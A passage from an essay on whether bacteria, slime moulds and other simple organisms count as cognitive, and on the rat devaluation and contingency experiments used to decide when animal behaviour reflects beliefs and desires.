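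Julius Adler found good evidence in 1969 that chemotaxis and metabolism are separate. *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use, because they resemble ones it can. Mutants that cannot metabolize the sugar galactose still swim towards it. So the bacterium can be attracted to a chemical without metabolizing it, which we would not expect if chemotaxis were just part of metabolism.

This supports the distinction, but it doesn't explain why this kind of coordination should be called "cognition". Van Duijn and colleagues appeal mainly to continuity. They say the bacterium has simple forms of perception, memory and action, which evolution expanded on until there were animals like us. But the ancestor of a trait need not be a simple version of it. Language presumably developed out of abilities that were not language, and cognition could have developed the same way.

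The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks that cognition evolved to let organisms control their behaviour in ways that help them cope with complex environments. He also thinks that it shades into basic processes such as metabolism, so we shouldn't expect to find a sharp lower limit to cognition. Even patchy food makes an environment complex in the relevant sense. *E. coli* gains from changing how often it tumbles because food is patchy, and would gain nothing if food were spread evenly through the water. On this view, a bacterium using chemotaxis does on a small scale what a rat does when it finds its way back to food.

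Lyon, a philosopher who has done much to promote the study of bacterial cognition, also starts from biology. She complains that cognition may be the only biological function that scientists measure against a single species, our own. Biologists don't judge whether a fish respires by how closely its breathing resembles ours. She defines biological cognition as the sensory and other information-processing mechanisms an organism uses to become familiar with, value and interact with its environment in order to survive, grow and reproduce. *E. coli* easily meets this definition. She lists eight capacities in a bacterial "toolkit": perception, valence (treating conditions as good or bad for oneself), behaviour, memory, learning, anticipation, combining several signals to decide what to do, and communication.

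Much depends on how one defines the items on the list, and Lyon is open about this. She gives a broad, biological sense and a narrow, human one for each of thirteen capacities. Four of them bear directly on belief and desire:

| Capacity | Broad sense | Narrow sense |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keeping information about a state of affairs for any length of time | Keeping information in a form that is separate from any immediate stimulus |
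| Learning | Behaviour that changes with experience | Classical conditioning, or being able to change the rules that govern one's behaviour |
| Motivation | Striving, with goals implicit in what the organism needs to survive | Behaviour driven by a goal that is explicit to the agent |
| Intentionality | Being directed towards an object | Having beliefs and desires |

Lyon therefore holds that cognition does not require beliefs and desires, which she sees as a narrow form of something bacteria have in a broader form. Van Duijn and colleagues would agree, though they think it unhelpful to argue over whether a bacterium really "decides" to tumble. None of them claims that *E. coli* has a belief about where the food is, so refuting them would require showing that bacteria lack something else cognition needs, such as representation.

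### Paramecia and crumpled shirts

Jerry Fodor, the American philosopher best known for arguing that thought takes place in an internal language, explained people's behaviour by their mental representations. He therefore faced the awkward question of why we shouldn't explain the behaviour of paramecia, which are single-celled pond creatures, in the same way. And if we do, why not that of paper clips, which also react to their surroundings, for example by expanding when heated?

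Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, summarises the answer Fodor gave in 1986. Some properties, such as the intensity of light, figure in laws of nature, and a law can connect light intensity directly to what happens in a light-sensitive cell. Being a crumpled shirt does not figure in any law of physics or of the senses, since crumpled shirts come in all colours and materials and reflect light in countless ways. Yet a person can pick them out of a pile of laundry, and Fodor thought we could explain this only by supposing that she represents them as crumpled shirts. A paramecium responds only to properties such as light and chemical concentration, so the laws alone explain what it does, and it needs no mental representations.

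Fodor's distinction puts *E. coli* in the same group as the paramecium. Adler's results suggest that the bacterium doesn't respond to food as such, because it swims just as readily towards a useless chemical that fits the receptor. If it could respond to food as such, Fodor would have a problem, because being food is arguably a property like being a crumpled shirt. Very different chemicals are food for different organisms, and food doesn't appear in any chemical law.

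Silvers finds Fodor's argument provocative but thinks it has counterexamples. One difficulty is that the shirt also affects the person only through light reaching her eyes, and laws govern every step. If we could list all the patterns of light and the effects of each, we might explain her behaviour without mentioning shirts, and then she wouldn't need mental representations either. Fodor could reply that the patterns have nothing in common except that crumpled shirts produce them. This is close to Bennett's reason for attributing the idea of a predator to an animal whose cries have no common sensory trigger.

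The more serious difficulty for our purposes is that Fodor's test considers which properties a creature responds to and ignores how it uses the information. Suppose an animal detects only brightness, but remembers how bright various places were and uses these memories to find shade when it is hot and warmth when it is cold. It would fail Fodor's test, yet its memories would be belief-like, because the same ones serve different goals. Fodor may well be right about bacteria, but he has not shown that they are ruled out because they respond only to lawful properties.

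### Perception and constancy

Tyler Burge, another American philosopher, drew the line elsewhere in a 2010 book. He distinguishes perception from mere sensory registration, in which an internal state covaries with a stimulus in a way that is useful to the organism. Perception adds constancy. When someone carries a white plate from sunlight into shade, much less light from it reaches her eyes, but she still sees a white plate. When a friend walks towards her, his image on her retina grows, but she doesn't see him getting bigger. In both cases, her visual system keeps track of one property of the object while the stimulation changes for other reasons.

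Burge holds that representation of the world begins with this ability. He denies that a biological function is enough for representation, because natural selection favors useful states, and a state can be useful without being accurate. A bacterium's receptors are useful if they usually lead it to food, and we can explain this without saying that anything inside the bacterium is true or false.

Burge grants that a paramecium acts in a primitive sense when it swims, since the whole organism moves itself rather than being pushed along. So he accepts that an organism can act on information without perception or belief.

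Perfect adaptation lets *E. coli* respond to relative changes in concentration across a wide range of background levels, rather as we see the same plate in different light. This is not enough for a constancy, which has to track some feature of the environment, such as the direction of better conditions, separately from other causes of the same stimulation. The bacteria in Macnab and Koshland's experiment could not do this. They responded to a rise in concentration everywhere just as they would to a rise caused by their own swimming. An organism with even a modest constancy might have told the two apart, for example by checking whether the rise continued when it changed direction.

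Burge's distinction seems sound, and *E. coli* is probably on the lower side of it. That is a reason to deny that the bacterium *perceives*. Lyon can accept this and still call the bacterium cognitive, but she would have to drop "perception" in Burge's sense from the toolkit.

### Adams on the mark of the cognitive

Fred Adams concludes that bacteria are not cognitive. Sims sets out and criticises Adams's 2018 argument in *A Continuum of Intentionality*. Adams accepts that bacteria and plants process information and adjust their behaviour to suit conditions, but he thinks cognition also requires representations that have *meaning*, as concepts do.

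Adams illustrates the difference between sensing and thinking with a warm room. Someone who senses that the room is getting warmer also senses that the average energy of the air molecules is going up, because these are the same thing. But she can *think* that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules. A thought presents its object in one particular way, while sensory information doesn't distinguish between things that always go together. Adams holds that nothing inside a bacterium could be true or false of the world outside, so people who attribute cognition to bacteria are talking about something other than cognition.

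The point about thought applies well to chemotaxis. The receptors carry information about a particular amino acid and about anything that reliably accompanies it. We could not find any process in the cell that distinguishes *amino acid* from *food* or *better this way*.

Adams concludes from this that bacteria are not cognitive, relying largely on what he takes cognitive scientists to mean by the word. Sims replies that they study many things that don't involve concepts. For example, they study how a baseball outfielder can catch a fly ball without calculating where it will land, by moving so that the ball stays steady in his field of view. They also study how vision guides movement, and how some people can respond to things they are not aware of seeing.

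The reply works against the claim that every cognitive *process* needs concepts, but less well against the claim that a cognitive *system* needs them, because the outfielder and the tennis player returning a serve both have plenty of concepts the rest of the time, while the bacterium never has any.

Keijzer (2020), in *Demarcating cognition*, argues more radically that what people currently mean by "cognition" should not settle the question. He wants it to be a scientific term, open to revision as "continent" was. Most geologists once found it absurd that continents could move, and the evidence changed their idea of what a continent is. He proposes that "cognition" should cover the ways in which all living systems maintain their metabolism through structures, behaviour and outside events, and he would leave the everyday word "mind" to intuition.

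The comparison with continental drift is limited. Geologists who disagreed about drift could point to the same land masses and ask whether they had moved. People who disagree about bacterial cognition have no agreed set of cognitive things to examine, and adopting Keijzer's proposal would mean choosing one. That choice may be sensible for a research programme, but it isn't a discovery that Adams has overlooked.

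### Whether cells remember and learn

A more empirical dispute concerns memory. Lyon notes that researchers found memory in bacteria more than four decades ago, but that even most microbiologists don't accept that it resembles the memory of complex vertebrates. She considers this a prejudice, because an organism can't detect change without some record of the past.

But Lyon's broad definition of memory, keeping information about a state of affairs for any length of time, seems to allow too much. When a room is close to the set temperature, the thermostat may have the heat on or off, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too warm. Its switch therefore keeps information about the past. If this is memory, having memory isn't strong evidence of cognition. Lyon can exclude the thermostat because it has no survival of its own to look after, but that excludes it for not being alive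 rather than for lacking memory.

Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, report other versions of this doubt. Loy and colleagues argue that there is no irrefutable evidence that "memory" and "learning" in organisms without neurons are even remotely like what cognitive scientists study under those names. The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that scientists can often use the same mathematics for a cell and an animal, for example by treating both as feedback controllers, but that this does not show that the two are related by descent or belong under one concept. The equation for methylation illustrates her point, since it describes an industrial temperature controller about as well as it describes a bacterium.

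Better evidence for learning comes from the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*. It is a single cell with millions of nuclei, and Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, reports that it can grow to 900 square centimetres and crawl at up to 5 centimetres an hour. Each part of it expands and contracts rhythmically. Food speeds up the rhythm nearby, which softens that part and makes more of the cell's contents flow there. Repellents such as light and some salts have the opposite effect.

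In 2016, Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour tested whether a slime mould could learn to ignore something unpleasant. Each slime mould had to cross a bridge of agar jelly to reach food. The bridge contained quinine for one group and caffeine for another. Slime moulds avoid both substances, but the amounts used were harmless. A control group had a plain bridge. The experiment took nine days.

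At first the slime moulds were slow to cross the bitter bridges. They gradually crossed faster, and by the sixth day they behaved much like the controls. After two days without the bitter substance, they were reluctant again. When the researchers switched the substances, slime moulds used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and those used to caffeine still avoided quinine.

A slime mould might cross more readily simply because its senses have dulled or its ability to pull back has worn out, but then it should have ignored the new substance in the last test as well. The results fit habituation, a simple form of learning in which an organism gradually stops responding to something that turns out not to matter. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims take results like this to show that habituation doesn't require neurons.

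The slime mould's change lasted for days and was specific to the substance it had been exposed to, so it is closer to animal learning than anything in the chemotaxis of *E. coli*. But habituation only weakens a response that was already there. Dretske's blue jay learns to avoid monarchs because an internal state gains control over its behaviour, whereas in the slime mould the quinine signal loses control. The experiment also doesn't show that the slime mould has stored the fact that quinine is harmless in a form it could use for anything else.

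Other famous slime-mould feats are weaker evidence of learning than they appear. Researchers have often tested slime moulds in mazes, but Reid points out that no slime mould had to solve the same maze twice, so the experiments test navigation rather than learning. In one maze, food at the centre gave off chemicals that could only spread along the passages, and the slime mould followed them in. In another experiment, the slime mould had to get out of a U-shaped trap to reach some sugar. It normally avoids its own slime trail, which keeps it from searching the same area again. When experimenters coated the whole surface with slime beforehand, it could no longer pick out its trail. The record that helps it out of the trap is therefore on the ground and not inside the cell, and Reid calls this an externalised spatial memory.

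*Stentor roeselii*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled pond creature, seems more to try one thing after another. Herbert Spencer Jennings reported in 1902 that when he bombarded it with an irritating red powder, it made a series of avoidance movements, each more effective than the last, and finally let go of its perch and swam off. Sims (2023), in *The Principle of Dynamic Holism*, reports that a team replicated this in 2019 with plastic beads in a toxic solution. He warns that *Stentor* encounters neither the powder nor the beads in a pond, so we still don't know what normally triggers the behaviour. This makes it hard to say what information the creature is using, or whether each step depends on the failure of the one before.

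### Oil droplets that follow gradients

Chemists can make oil droplets that also follow chemical gradients. A reaction on the droplet's surface makes the surface tension uneven, and the resulting flow moves the droplet. In 2010, István Lagzi and colleagues got a droplet through a small maze by placing acid at the exit. Such droplets are an example of "active materials", synthetic things that propel themselves. Some active materials also avoid obstacles and move in groups.

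Brancazio and Meyer, in *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition*, discuss a dilemma that the philosopher Patrick McGivern raised about using droplets as simple models of cognition, as some scientists suggest. On one account, such a model explains a behaviour by sharing its essential features, and so by being an instance of it. For example, a grid with far fewer particles than a real fluid can explain how fluids flow because the grid itself flows in the relevant sense. On this account, droplets must either be cognitive themselves or be no use as models of cognition.

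Brancazio and Meyer deny that droplets are cognitive. They follow the basal cognition programme, which studies cognition from the simplest organisms upwards and treats it as serving an organism's needs. They find nothing in the organisation or behaviour of droplets that meets this standard. They escape the dilemma by rejecting the account of models as applied to cognition, because cognition, unlike fluid flow, isn't one pattern of behaviour. We can therefore learn about cognition from a droplet that has none. If people assume that following a gradient requires internal representations, a droplet that follows one without them shows that the assumption is wrong.

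This seems right, but it is a problem for anyone who thinks that information-guided action is sufficient for cognition. One could say that the droplet isn't guided by information, since the gradient acts directly on its surface and no internal state registers anything. That is a reasonable reply about droplets, but not about thermostats, which have a sensor separate from the thing it controls. To exclude thermostats, Lyon and van Duijn and colleagues need their further requirement that the system be alive and act in ways that keep it alive. So on their view, acting on information is sufficient for cognition only in a living thing.

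The most recent reviews are more cautious than either the enthusiasts or Adams. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims recommend treating the extent of cognition as an open empirical question, without assuming either that all life is cognitive or that only animals with neurons are. They compare the field with research on how animal bodies develop. In the 1980s, biologists were surprised to find that very different animals share genes that lay out the body from front to back. They then had to explain why animals that share these genes look so different. Similarly, bacteria in a colony and neurons in a brain both signal with potassium ions, and both may use these signals for memory, but researchers still have to explain why the resulting memories differ so much. A similarity also does not show common descent, because evolution may have produced the same ability more than once.

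Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims expect the search for such capacities in simple organisms to become a routine part of comparative research, but not to bring the revolution in cognitive science that some of its supporters predict. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, worries more that a word like "memory" explains very little if it covers everything from changes in synapses to the regulation of genes. He prefers to trace the evolution of *coordination*, or how an organism regulates its parts and its behaviour as a whole in response to signals, and to leave open which forms of it are cognitive. He also suggests reserving "cognition" for fairly rapid, reversible coordination. His analysis covers only multicellular animals, but speed and reversibility alone would not exclude *E. coli*, whose signals take milliseconds and wear off within minutes.

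### Describing and directing at once

Even if *E. coli* has representations, they need not be beliefs or desires. In 1995 the philosopher Ruth Millikan described a kind of representation more basic than either, which she named "pushmi-pullyu representations" after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. One example is the call a hen makes when she finds food, which brings her chicks running. The call means something like *there is food here* and also *come and eat*. It has both directions of fit at once, because it can go wrong if there is no food or if the chicks stay where they are.

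She argued that purely descriptive states, such as beliefs, need more machinery because the creature needs a way to combine them with its goals. A state that both describes and directs can produce action without this step.

The level of CheY-P in *E. coli* fits this description well. A low level amounts to *conditions are improving, keep going*, and a high level to *conditions are getting worse, turn*. To settle what the signal represents, Millikan asks what must be true for the response to do what natural selection favoured it for. Long runs helped the ancestors of *E. coli* because conditions ahead were usually better. By this standard, the signal misrepresented the situation in Macnab and Koshland's experiment, where no direction was better than any other. It also does so when a bacterium swims towards a chemical that it can't use.

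Burge would object that this confuses failing to be useful with being inaccurate. Bennett would probably say that we can describe the whole process in terms of receptors and methyl groups, so we don't need to mention representation. These are good reasons to doubt that the bacterium represents anything, and at least as good reasons to doubt that it has beliefs.

Sims holds a similar view about yeast. When glucose starts to run low, some wild strains begin making what they need to digest another sugar, galactose, before the glucose is gone. This uses energy now but benefits the cell later. Sims thinks the internal processes behind it both describe a coming shortage and direct the cell to prepare for it. He calls this weak intentionality and places it at the opposite end of a continuum from conceptual thought.

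To divide the bacterium's state into a belief and a desire, we would need to find two parts, either of which could change while the other stayed the same. The signalling pathway has no such parts. More food and less poison both lower the level of CheY-P, so the signal that reaches the motors carries no information about which of the two has happened. The methyl groups hold information about the past, but only enough for a comparison over a few seconds, and the cell uses it only to adjust its tumbling. The cell has no record of where food was that it could use later for some other purpose.

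The best candidate for a desire in *E. coli* is probably the effect of being well fed. When the cell has plenty of glucose, it makes fewer flagella and so swims less, which looks a bit like a loss of appetite. But having fewer flagella doesn't make the cell use what it has registered about its surroundings to pursue something else.

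## Rats pressing levers for food

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food is a better subject than a bacterium. Nothing in a bacterium separates what it wants from what it has registered about its surroundings, so an experimenter can't change the first and leave the second alone. With the rat, she can make the food less attractive or change what the lever does, and then see whether the rat presses less. If a belief and a desire together make the rat press, either change should reduce the pressing.

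In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned this idea into a requirement. They held that we should not explain what an animal does by its beliefs and desires unless experiments show that the action depends on:

- a belief that the action causes access to some outcome, which they write as *cause (R, access (O))*, with R for the response and O for the outcome;
- a desire for that outcome.

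The belief and the desire also have to lead to the action rationally. A rat that wants food and believes that pressing the lever produces it has a reason to press. It would not have that reason if either the desire or the belief were missing. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed when it depends on both in this way.

The main rival explanation is the law of effect, which the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed in the early twentieth century after watching cats learn to escape from boxes. A reward strengthens the connection between a situation and whatever the animal has just done in it, so the same situation becomes more likely to set off the same action. On this account, the food helps to form a habit of pressing when the rat sees the lever, but nothing in that habit represents the food.

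### Making the food unattractive

Both explanations fit a rat that presses, eats and then presses more often. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported an experiment that could separate them. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe how it worked:

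1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. The rats then ate pellets and had an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several such pairings, they ate fewer pellets. A comparison group also had pellets and injections, but at separate times, so these rats had no reason to connect the two.
3. All the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

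The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the comparison group.

It matters that no pellets arrived during the test. If they had, a rat in the first group would have pressed, tasted something disgusting, and perhaps lost its habit of pressing, which the law of effect can explain. But no rat had ever pressed the lever and then tasted a disgusting pellet. To press less from the start, a rat had to combine what it had learned in training (the lever produces pellets) with what it had learned afterwards (the pellets are nasty). A habit contains no information about pellets, so a change in the pellets alone can't affect it.

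The comparison group had the same number of injections, which helps rule out the possibility that the illness just made the rats sluggish or put them off the whole place. A design with two actions helps more. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which a rat learns to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, and then eats as much as it likes of one of them. If it then favours the action that used to produce the other food, sluggishness can't explain the preference, because it would affect both actions.

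The American psychologist Robert Rescorla trained thirsty rats to perform different actions for drinks that differed only in an added flavour. When he later paired one flavour with illness, the rats performed the action for that drink less often, so they had learned which drink each action produced and not just that each produced something good.

### When an action becomes a habit

Rats don't always pass this test. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing with rats that had earned 500. After he made the pellets unattractive, the first group pressed less, but the second group pressed about as much as rats that still liked them, because the extra practice had made pressing a habit.

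Dickinson argued in 1985 that the effect of long practice depends on whether the animal still experiences a correlation between how much it presses and how much food it gets, and not on repetition alone. An animal that has practised for a long time presses at a steady, high rate. It rarely finds out what happens when it presses less, so it no longer experiences the food as depending on its pressing.

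If he is right, habits should also form sooner when extra effort makes little difference to the amount of food. Suppose that one press in ten, at random, produces a pellet. A rat that presses 10 times a minute gets about 1 pellet a minute, and if it presses 20 times a minute it gets about 2. Now suppose instead that a pellet becomes available at random, after a minute on average, and the next press collects it. The average time between pellets is one minute plus the wait for that press:

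- at 10 presses a minute, 1 / (1 + 1/10) ≈ 0.91 pellets a minute
- at 20 presses a minute, 1 / (1 + 1/20) ≈ 0.95 pellets a minute

Doing twice the work now gets the rat only about 5 per cent more food. Experimenters have generally found that rats trained on the second kind of schedule are less sensitive to devaluation than rats trained on the first, as Dickinson's explanation predicts.

In 2011 Klossek and colleagues found further evidence in young children, whom they trained to perform two actions that each played a different video clip. Some children always had both actions available, and others had only one at a time. The two groups performed each action about equally often during training. The experimenters then showed one clip until the children were tired of it. Children who had been able to choose now preferred the action for the other clip, while the rest performed both actions equally.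 Having a choice presumably kept reminding the first group that they saw a clip only if they performed its action.

Even rats that pass the devaluation test usually keep pressing the lever a little. Butterfill (2022), in *Lecture 02*, points out that this is puzzling if each action is either a habit or goal-directed. If the pressing is a habit, devaluation shouldn't reduce it, and if it is goal-directed, the rat has no reason to continue. He proposes that habitual and goal-directed processes can influence the same action at once. People show the same mixture. In a study he cites, cinemagoers with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more of it than others did, even when it was stale and they disliked it.

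Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that psychologists have had trouble producing the full transition from action to habit in people. Some apparent habits may also result from weak devaluation. A person who has eaten a lot of chocolate but would still like a little more has a good reason to keep working for it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that experimenters can mistake such goal-directed actions for habits. This mistake is less likely with rats that refuse the food even when they don't have to work for it.

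Habits matter for the necessity question because a rat can make the same movement with or without a belief and desire behind it. The well-practised rat is much like the tennis player returning a serve. Its pressing is cognition on Neisser's definition but fails the requirement on processes. The rat itself can still meet the requirement on systems, because it had a belief and a desire about the food earlier in its training.

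### Changing what the lever does

Devaluation tests for the desire. To test for the belief, experimenters keep the food attractive and change whether the rat needs to press to get it. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press for pellets and then starts getting the same pellets whether or not it presses. We can measure what has changed with a simple difference:

Δ*P* = *P*(food | press) − *P*(food | no press)

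Suppose food arrives in 5 per cent of the seconds in which the rat presses and never otherwise, so Δ*P* is 0.05. If the experimenter adds free food in 5 per cent of the seconds without a press, Δ*P* falls to zero, although pressing still produces food as often as before. Psychologists call this contingency degradation. Rats press less after it, which is hard to explain if only how often a reward follows pressing matters.

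Free food could reduce pressing for simpler reasons, such as filling the rat up or keeping it busy at the food tray. *Controlling one's world*, a study of marmosets (small South American monkeys), shows how to account for this. Each marmoset learned two actions that produced different juices. The experimenters then gave out free juice, which was sometimes the juice the marmoset was working for and sometimes a different one. Either juice would distract a monkey or quench its thirst, but only the same juice makes the action pointless. The experimenters counted the marmosets as goal-directed if they responded less when the free juice was the same than when it was different, which they did.

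An animal's sensitivity to what its action causes can change separately from its sensitivity to what the outcome is worth. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, experimenters briefly changed the reward schedule for well-trained rats to make an old memory alterable, and gave some of them MK-801, a drug that can keep such a memory from settling again. Rats given saline instead were later sensitive both to the value of the food and to what the lever did. The drugged rats were still sensitive to the food's value but much less sensitive to what the lever did.

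The drugged rats' remaining behaviour could come from Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns a link between a place or a signal and food, as when Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal for food. The experimenters noticed that rats poked their noses into the food tray less often after devaluation, and approaching the tray may depend only on such a link. The behaviour therefore doesn't establish that the drugged rats had lost a belief and kept a desire. An animal can pass the devaluation test without believing that its action causes anything, which is a good reason to insist on both tests.

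### Tasting the food again

In 1988 and 1989, Dickinson and G. R. Dawson studied how rats' desires change when they go from hungry to thirsty. A thirsty rat should have more use for sugar solution than for dry food pellets. If it has learned to get each with a different action, one would expect it to favour the action that brings sugar solution. To the experimenters' surprise, the rats did this only if they had consumed both foods while thirsty before the test.

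Becoming thirsty doesn't by itself seem to make a rat value sugar solution more. The rat has to learn how good the solution is when it's thirsty by drinking some while thirsty, which Dickinson and others call incentive learning. The same thing happens with hunger. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed that rats trained while hungry press the lever just as much when they are less hungry, unless they have already eaten the pellets when less hungry.

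Illness can work like this too. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sucrose in a single session and made them ill straight afterwards. The next time they saw the lever, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted sucrose again in between. If they had simply learned that sucrose leads to illness, they should have pressed less even without tasting it again. The illness apparently made the taste disgusting, but the rats had to experience the disgust before it affected what they would work for.

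Rescorla then got a different result. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After a single illness following one of the foods, they performed the action for that food less often, even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues thought the layout of the equipment might explain the difference. In their earlier experiments, the rats had to push open a panel to reach the sucrose after pressing the lever. Panel pushing had always declined straight after the illness, as Rescorla's lever presses and chain pulls did. Rescorla's equipment had no panel, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the last thing his rats did before they reached the food.

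To test this, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sucrose. Half pressed a lever and then pulled a chain, and half did the reverse. Eight rats had the illness injection immediately after the sucrose session, and the other eight had it six hours later, too late for them to connect it with the sucrose. During the session, both groups had performed each action about five and a half to seven times a minute. The next day, the rats had the lever and chain but no sucrose. In a second experiment, rats had the immediate injection and then tasted either sucrose again or water.

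| Experience after training | First action in the sequence | Action just before the sucrose |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate illness, compared with delayed illness | No reduction | Clear reduction |
| Immediate illness and then sucrose, compared with illness and then water | Clear reduction | No further reduction |

Balleine and colleagues conclude that different processes control the two actions. The action just before the food depends on a Pavlovian process, while the earlier action depends on the value the rat has learned by tasting the food.

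This fits our definition of a desire-like state, because the rat has something that assigns a value to sucrose and combines with what it knows about the lever. The qualification is that the rat's current need doesn't determine that value, which can be badly out of date. A rat that has been ill and hasn't tasted sucrose since will work for something that it is about to find disgusting. Carruthers could say that the rat's desire is mistaken, because it represents the sucrose as better than it is. Someone who thinks that desires can't be mistaken would have to say that the rat has a mistaken belief about how good sucrose is.

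Insects can pass a form of the devaluation test too. In 2019 Makoto Mizunami and colleagues reported that crickets trained to associate an odour with water stopped responding to the odour once they had drunk their fill. Crickets given much more training kept responding. Adams's rats showed a similar pattern, but the crickets' training was Pavlovian, meaning that they got water whatever they did. The result therefore shows that a cricket's response can depend on the current value of water, but not that the cricket has any information about what its own actions produce.

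### Food that retreats

Many people would say that a cat goes to its bowl because it wants food and thinks there is food in the bowl. Jerry Fodor explained the behaviour of his own cat, Greycat, in this way. Heyes and Dickinson argued that an animal may approach food without any belief about what approaching achieves, even though approaching food looks about as purposeful as anything an animal does.

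One of their examples was an experiment that Wayne Hershberger published in 1986. He put chicks in a runway with a moving food bowl. When a chick walked towards the bowl, the bowl retreated at twice the chick's speed, and when the chick walked away, the bowl moved towards it at twice its speed. The chick could therefore reach the food only by walking away from it. The chicks mostly kept chasing the bowl and got to the food only about 30 per cent of the time.

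An omission schedule is an arrangement in which a response prevents the reward. If the chicks approached because they believed that approaching gets food, they should have dropped the belief when it proved wrong. The philosopher Colin Allen and the animal behaviour biologist Marc Bekoff disagreed in a 1995 critique. They suggested that reaching the food 30 per cent of the time might be enough to maintain the belief. Many people keep using a method that works less than a third of the time, particularly if they haven't noticed a better one.

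In reply, Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon on another omission schedule. A small visual stimulus had always come before food, and the pigeon had started pecking at it, as pigeons do with such signals. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever it pecked. Over 40 trials, the pigeon went twice through the following cycle:

1. It pecked at the stimulus, so no food came.
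2. Since food no longer followed the stimulus, the pigeon gradually stopped pecking.
3. With no pecks to cancel it, food followed the stimulus again.
4. The stimulus became attractive again, and the pigeon went back to pecking.

Heyes and Dickinson add that this cycle can often continue indefinitely. This is a good answer to Allen and Bekoff. If the pigeon believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have made it more doubtful, but instead it caused the pigeon to resume pecking. A Pavlovian link between the stimulus and food explains the whole cycle, including the seemingly perverse return to pecking.

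The example shows only that this pigeon's pecking is not goal-directed. Pigeons may have beliefs and desires that guide other behaviour. This bird may also have had some information about the schedule but been unable to stop itself from pecking, just as people scratch a rash even when they know that scratching makes it worse.

### Allen and Bekoff's wider objections

Allen and Bekoff also questioned whether any experiment could settle what an animal believes. They followed the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that we can't test a hypothesis by itself, because we can always save it by changing some other assumption. If a rat keeps pressing after devaluation, it may have no beliefs about the lever, or the experimenter may have failed to change what the rat wants.

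Heyes and Dickinson accept this and point out that they said so in 1990. They recommend their criteria as practical, but don't claim that any single experiment is decisive. Dickinson and Dawson's discovery shows how easily a researcher can go wrong. She might make rats thirsty, see no change in how they work for sugar solution, and conclude that no desire is involved. But if the rats have never drunk sugar solution while thirsty, making them thirsty hasn't yet changed their desire for it.

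Heyes and Dickinson think the opposite mistake is more common, because explaining things by beliefs and desires comes so naturally to people that hardly anything stops them. People could say that a sunflower turns because it wants light, or that a mimosa folds its leaves because it thinks something is attacking. Heyes and Dickinson argue that nobody will take beliefs and desires seriously as real internal states until someone can specify when *not* to attribute them. The same worry came up with the thermostat. Bennett tried to address it by asking whether a single mechanism explains the behaviour, while Heyes and Dickinson try changing the supposed belief or desire.

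Allen and Bekoff objected that the criteria take too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. They also argued that mental states can affect behaviour in ways other than reasoning about how to get what one wants. For example, a predator may have a "search image" that makes it better at spotting one kind of prey, and a bee may have a "cognitive map" of its surroundings. These might be real representations even if none of the behaviour they influence passes the devaluation and contingency tests.

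Heyes and Dickinson agree that a belief and a desire can cause behaviour that their content doesn't rationally support. A man who wants to impress an audience and thinks he is about to fail may start to sweat, though he doesn't sweat in order to impress anyone. But they ask how an observer could distinguish such behaviour in an animal from behaviour with no belief behind it. They see no way to show that a search image or a map means anything *to the animal* unless it sometimes guides actions that make sense given its content.

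They argue that behaviour well suited to an animal's way of life doesn't show that the animal has beliefs. Natural selection tends to produce behaviour that works, so even behaviour without beliefs behind it will usually look rational where the species normally lives. Food in the wild doesn't move away at twice the speed of an approaching chick, so a chick that simply heads for food does as well as one that knows why approaching is a good idea. Only an artificial arrangement such as Hershberger's can distinguish the two.

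The point about adaptiveness seems correct, and it also applies to the digger wasp and *E. coli*. But strange situations are better for confirming that an animal has beliefs than for ruling it out. An animal that adjusts sensibly to a situation its ancestors never met probably has some information about what its actions cause, but one that fails may only have beliefs about the thing the experimenter changed that are hard to revise. Human intuitions about physics also go wrong in strange conditions.

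Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, argues that scientists shouldn't define what it takes to have states that are about things before they have compared many animals and machines. Chemists once identified gold by its colour, hardness and density. If they had defined gold by these properties, they would have prejudged a question they could only settle later, by studying atomic structure. Similarly, the devaluation test might be a useful sign of beliefs and desires without defining what they are.

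He suggests other starting points, one of which is whether an animal can treat its own perceptions as misleading. A thermostat can't distinguish a warm room from someone pushing on its metal coil. Vervet monkeys may be able to make such distinctions. Researchers put low-ranking males in a cage with an infant, and the males were less aggressive when they could see its mother watching through clear glass than when she was behind a metal sheet or a one-way mirror. Females that had seen the males' behaviour, even through the mirror, later adjusted their aggression towards them accordingly. After a few such experiences, some males spent more time inspecting the mirror than they spent with the infant.

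Allen calls this evidence anecdotal, and thinks it only suggests that the monkeys distinguish between seeming unobserved and being unobserved. Heyes and Dickinson could reply that the males might just have learned to associate the mirror with being attacked. To answer that, someone would have to change what the mirror does and see how the males respond, which is the sort of experiment Heyes and Dickinson recommend.

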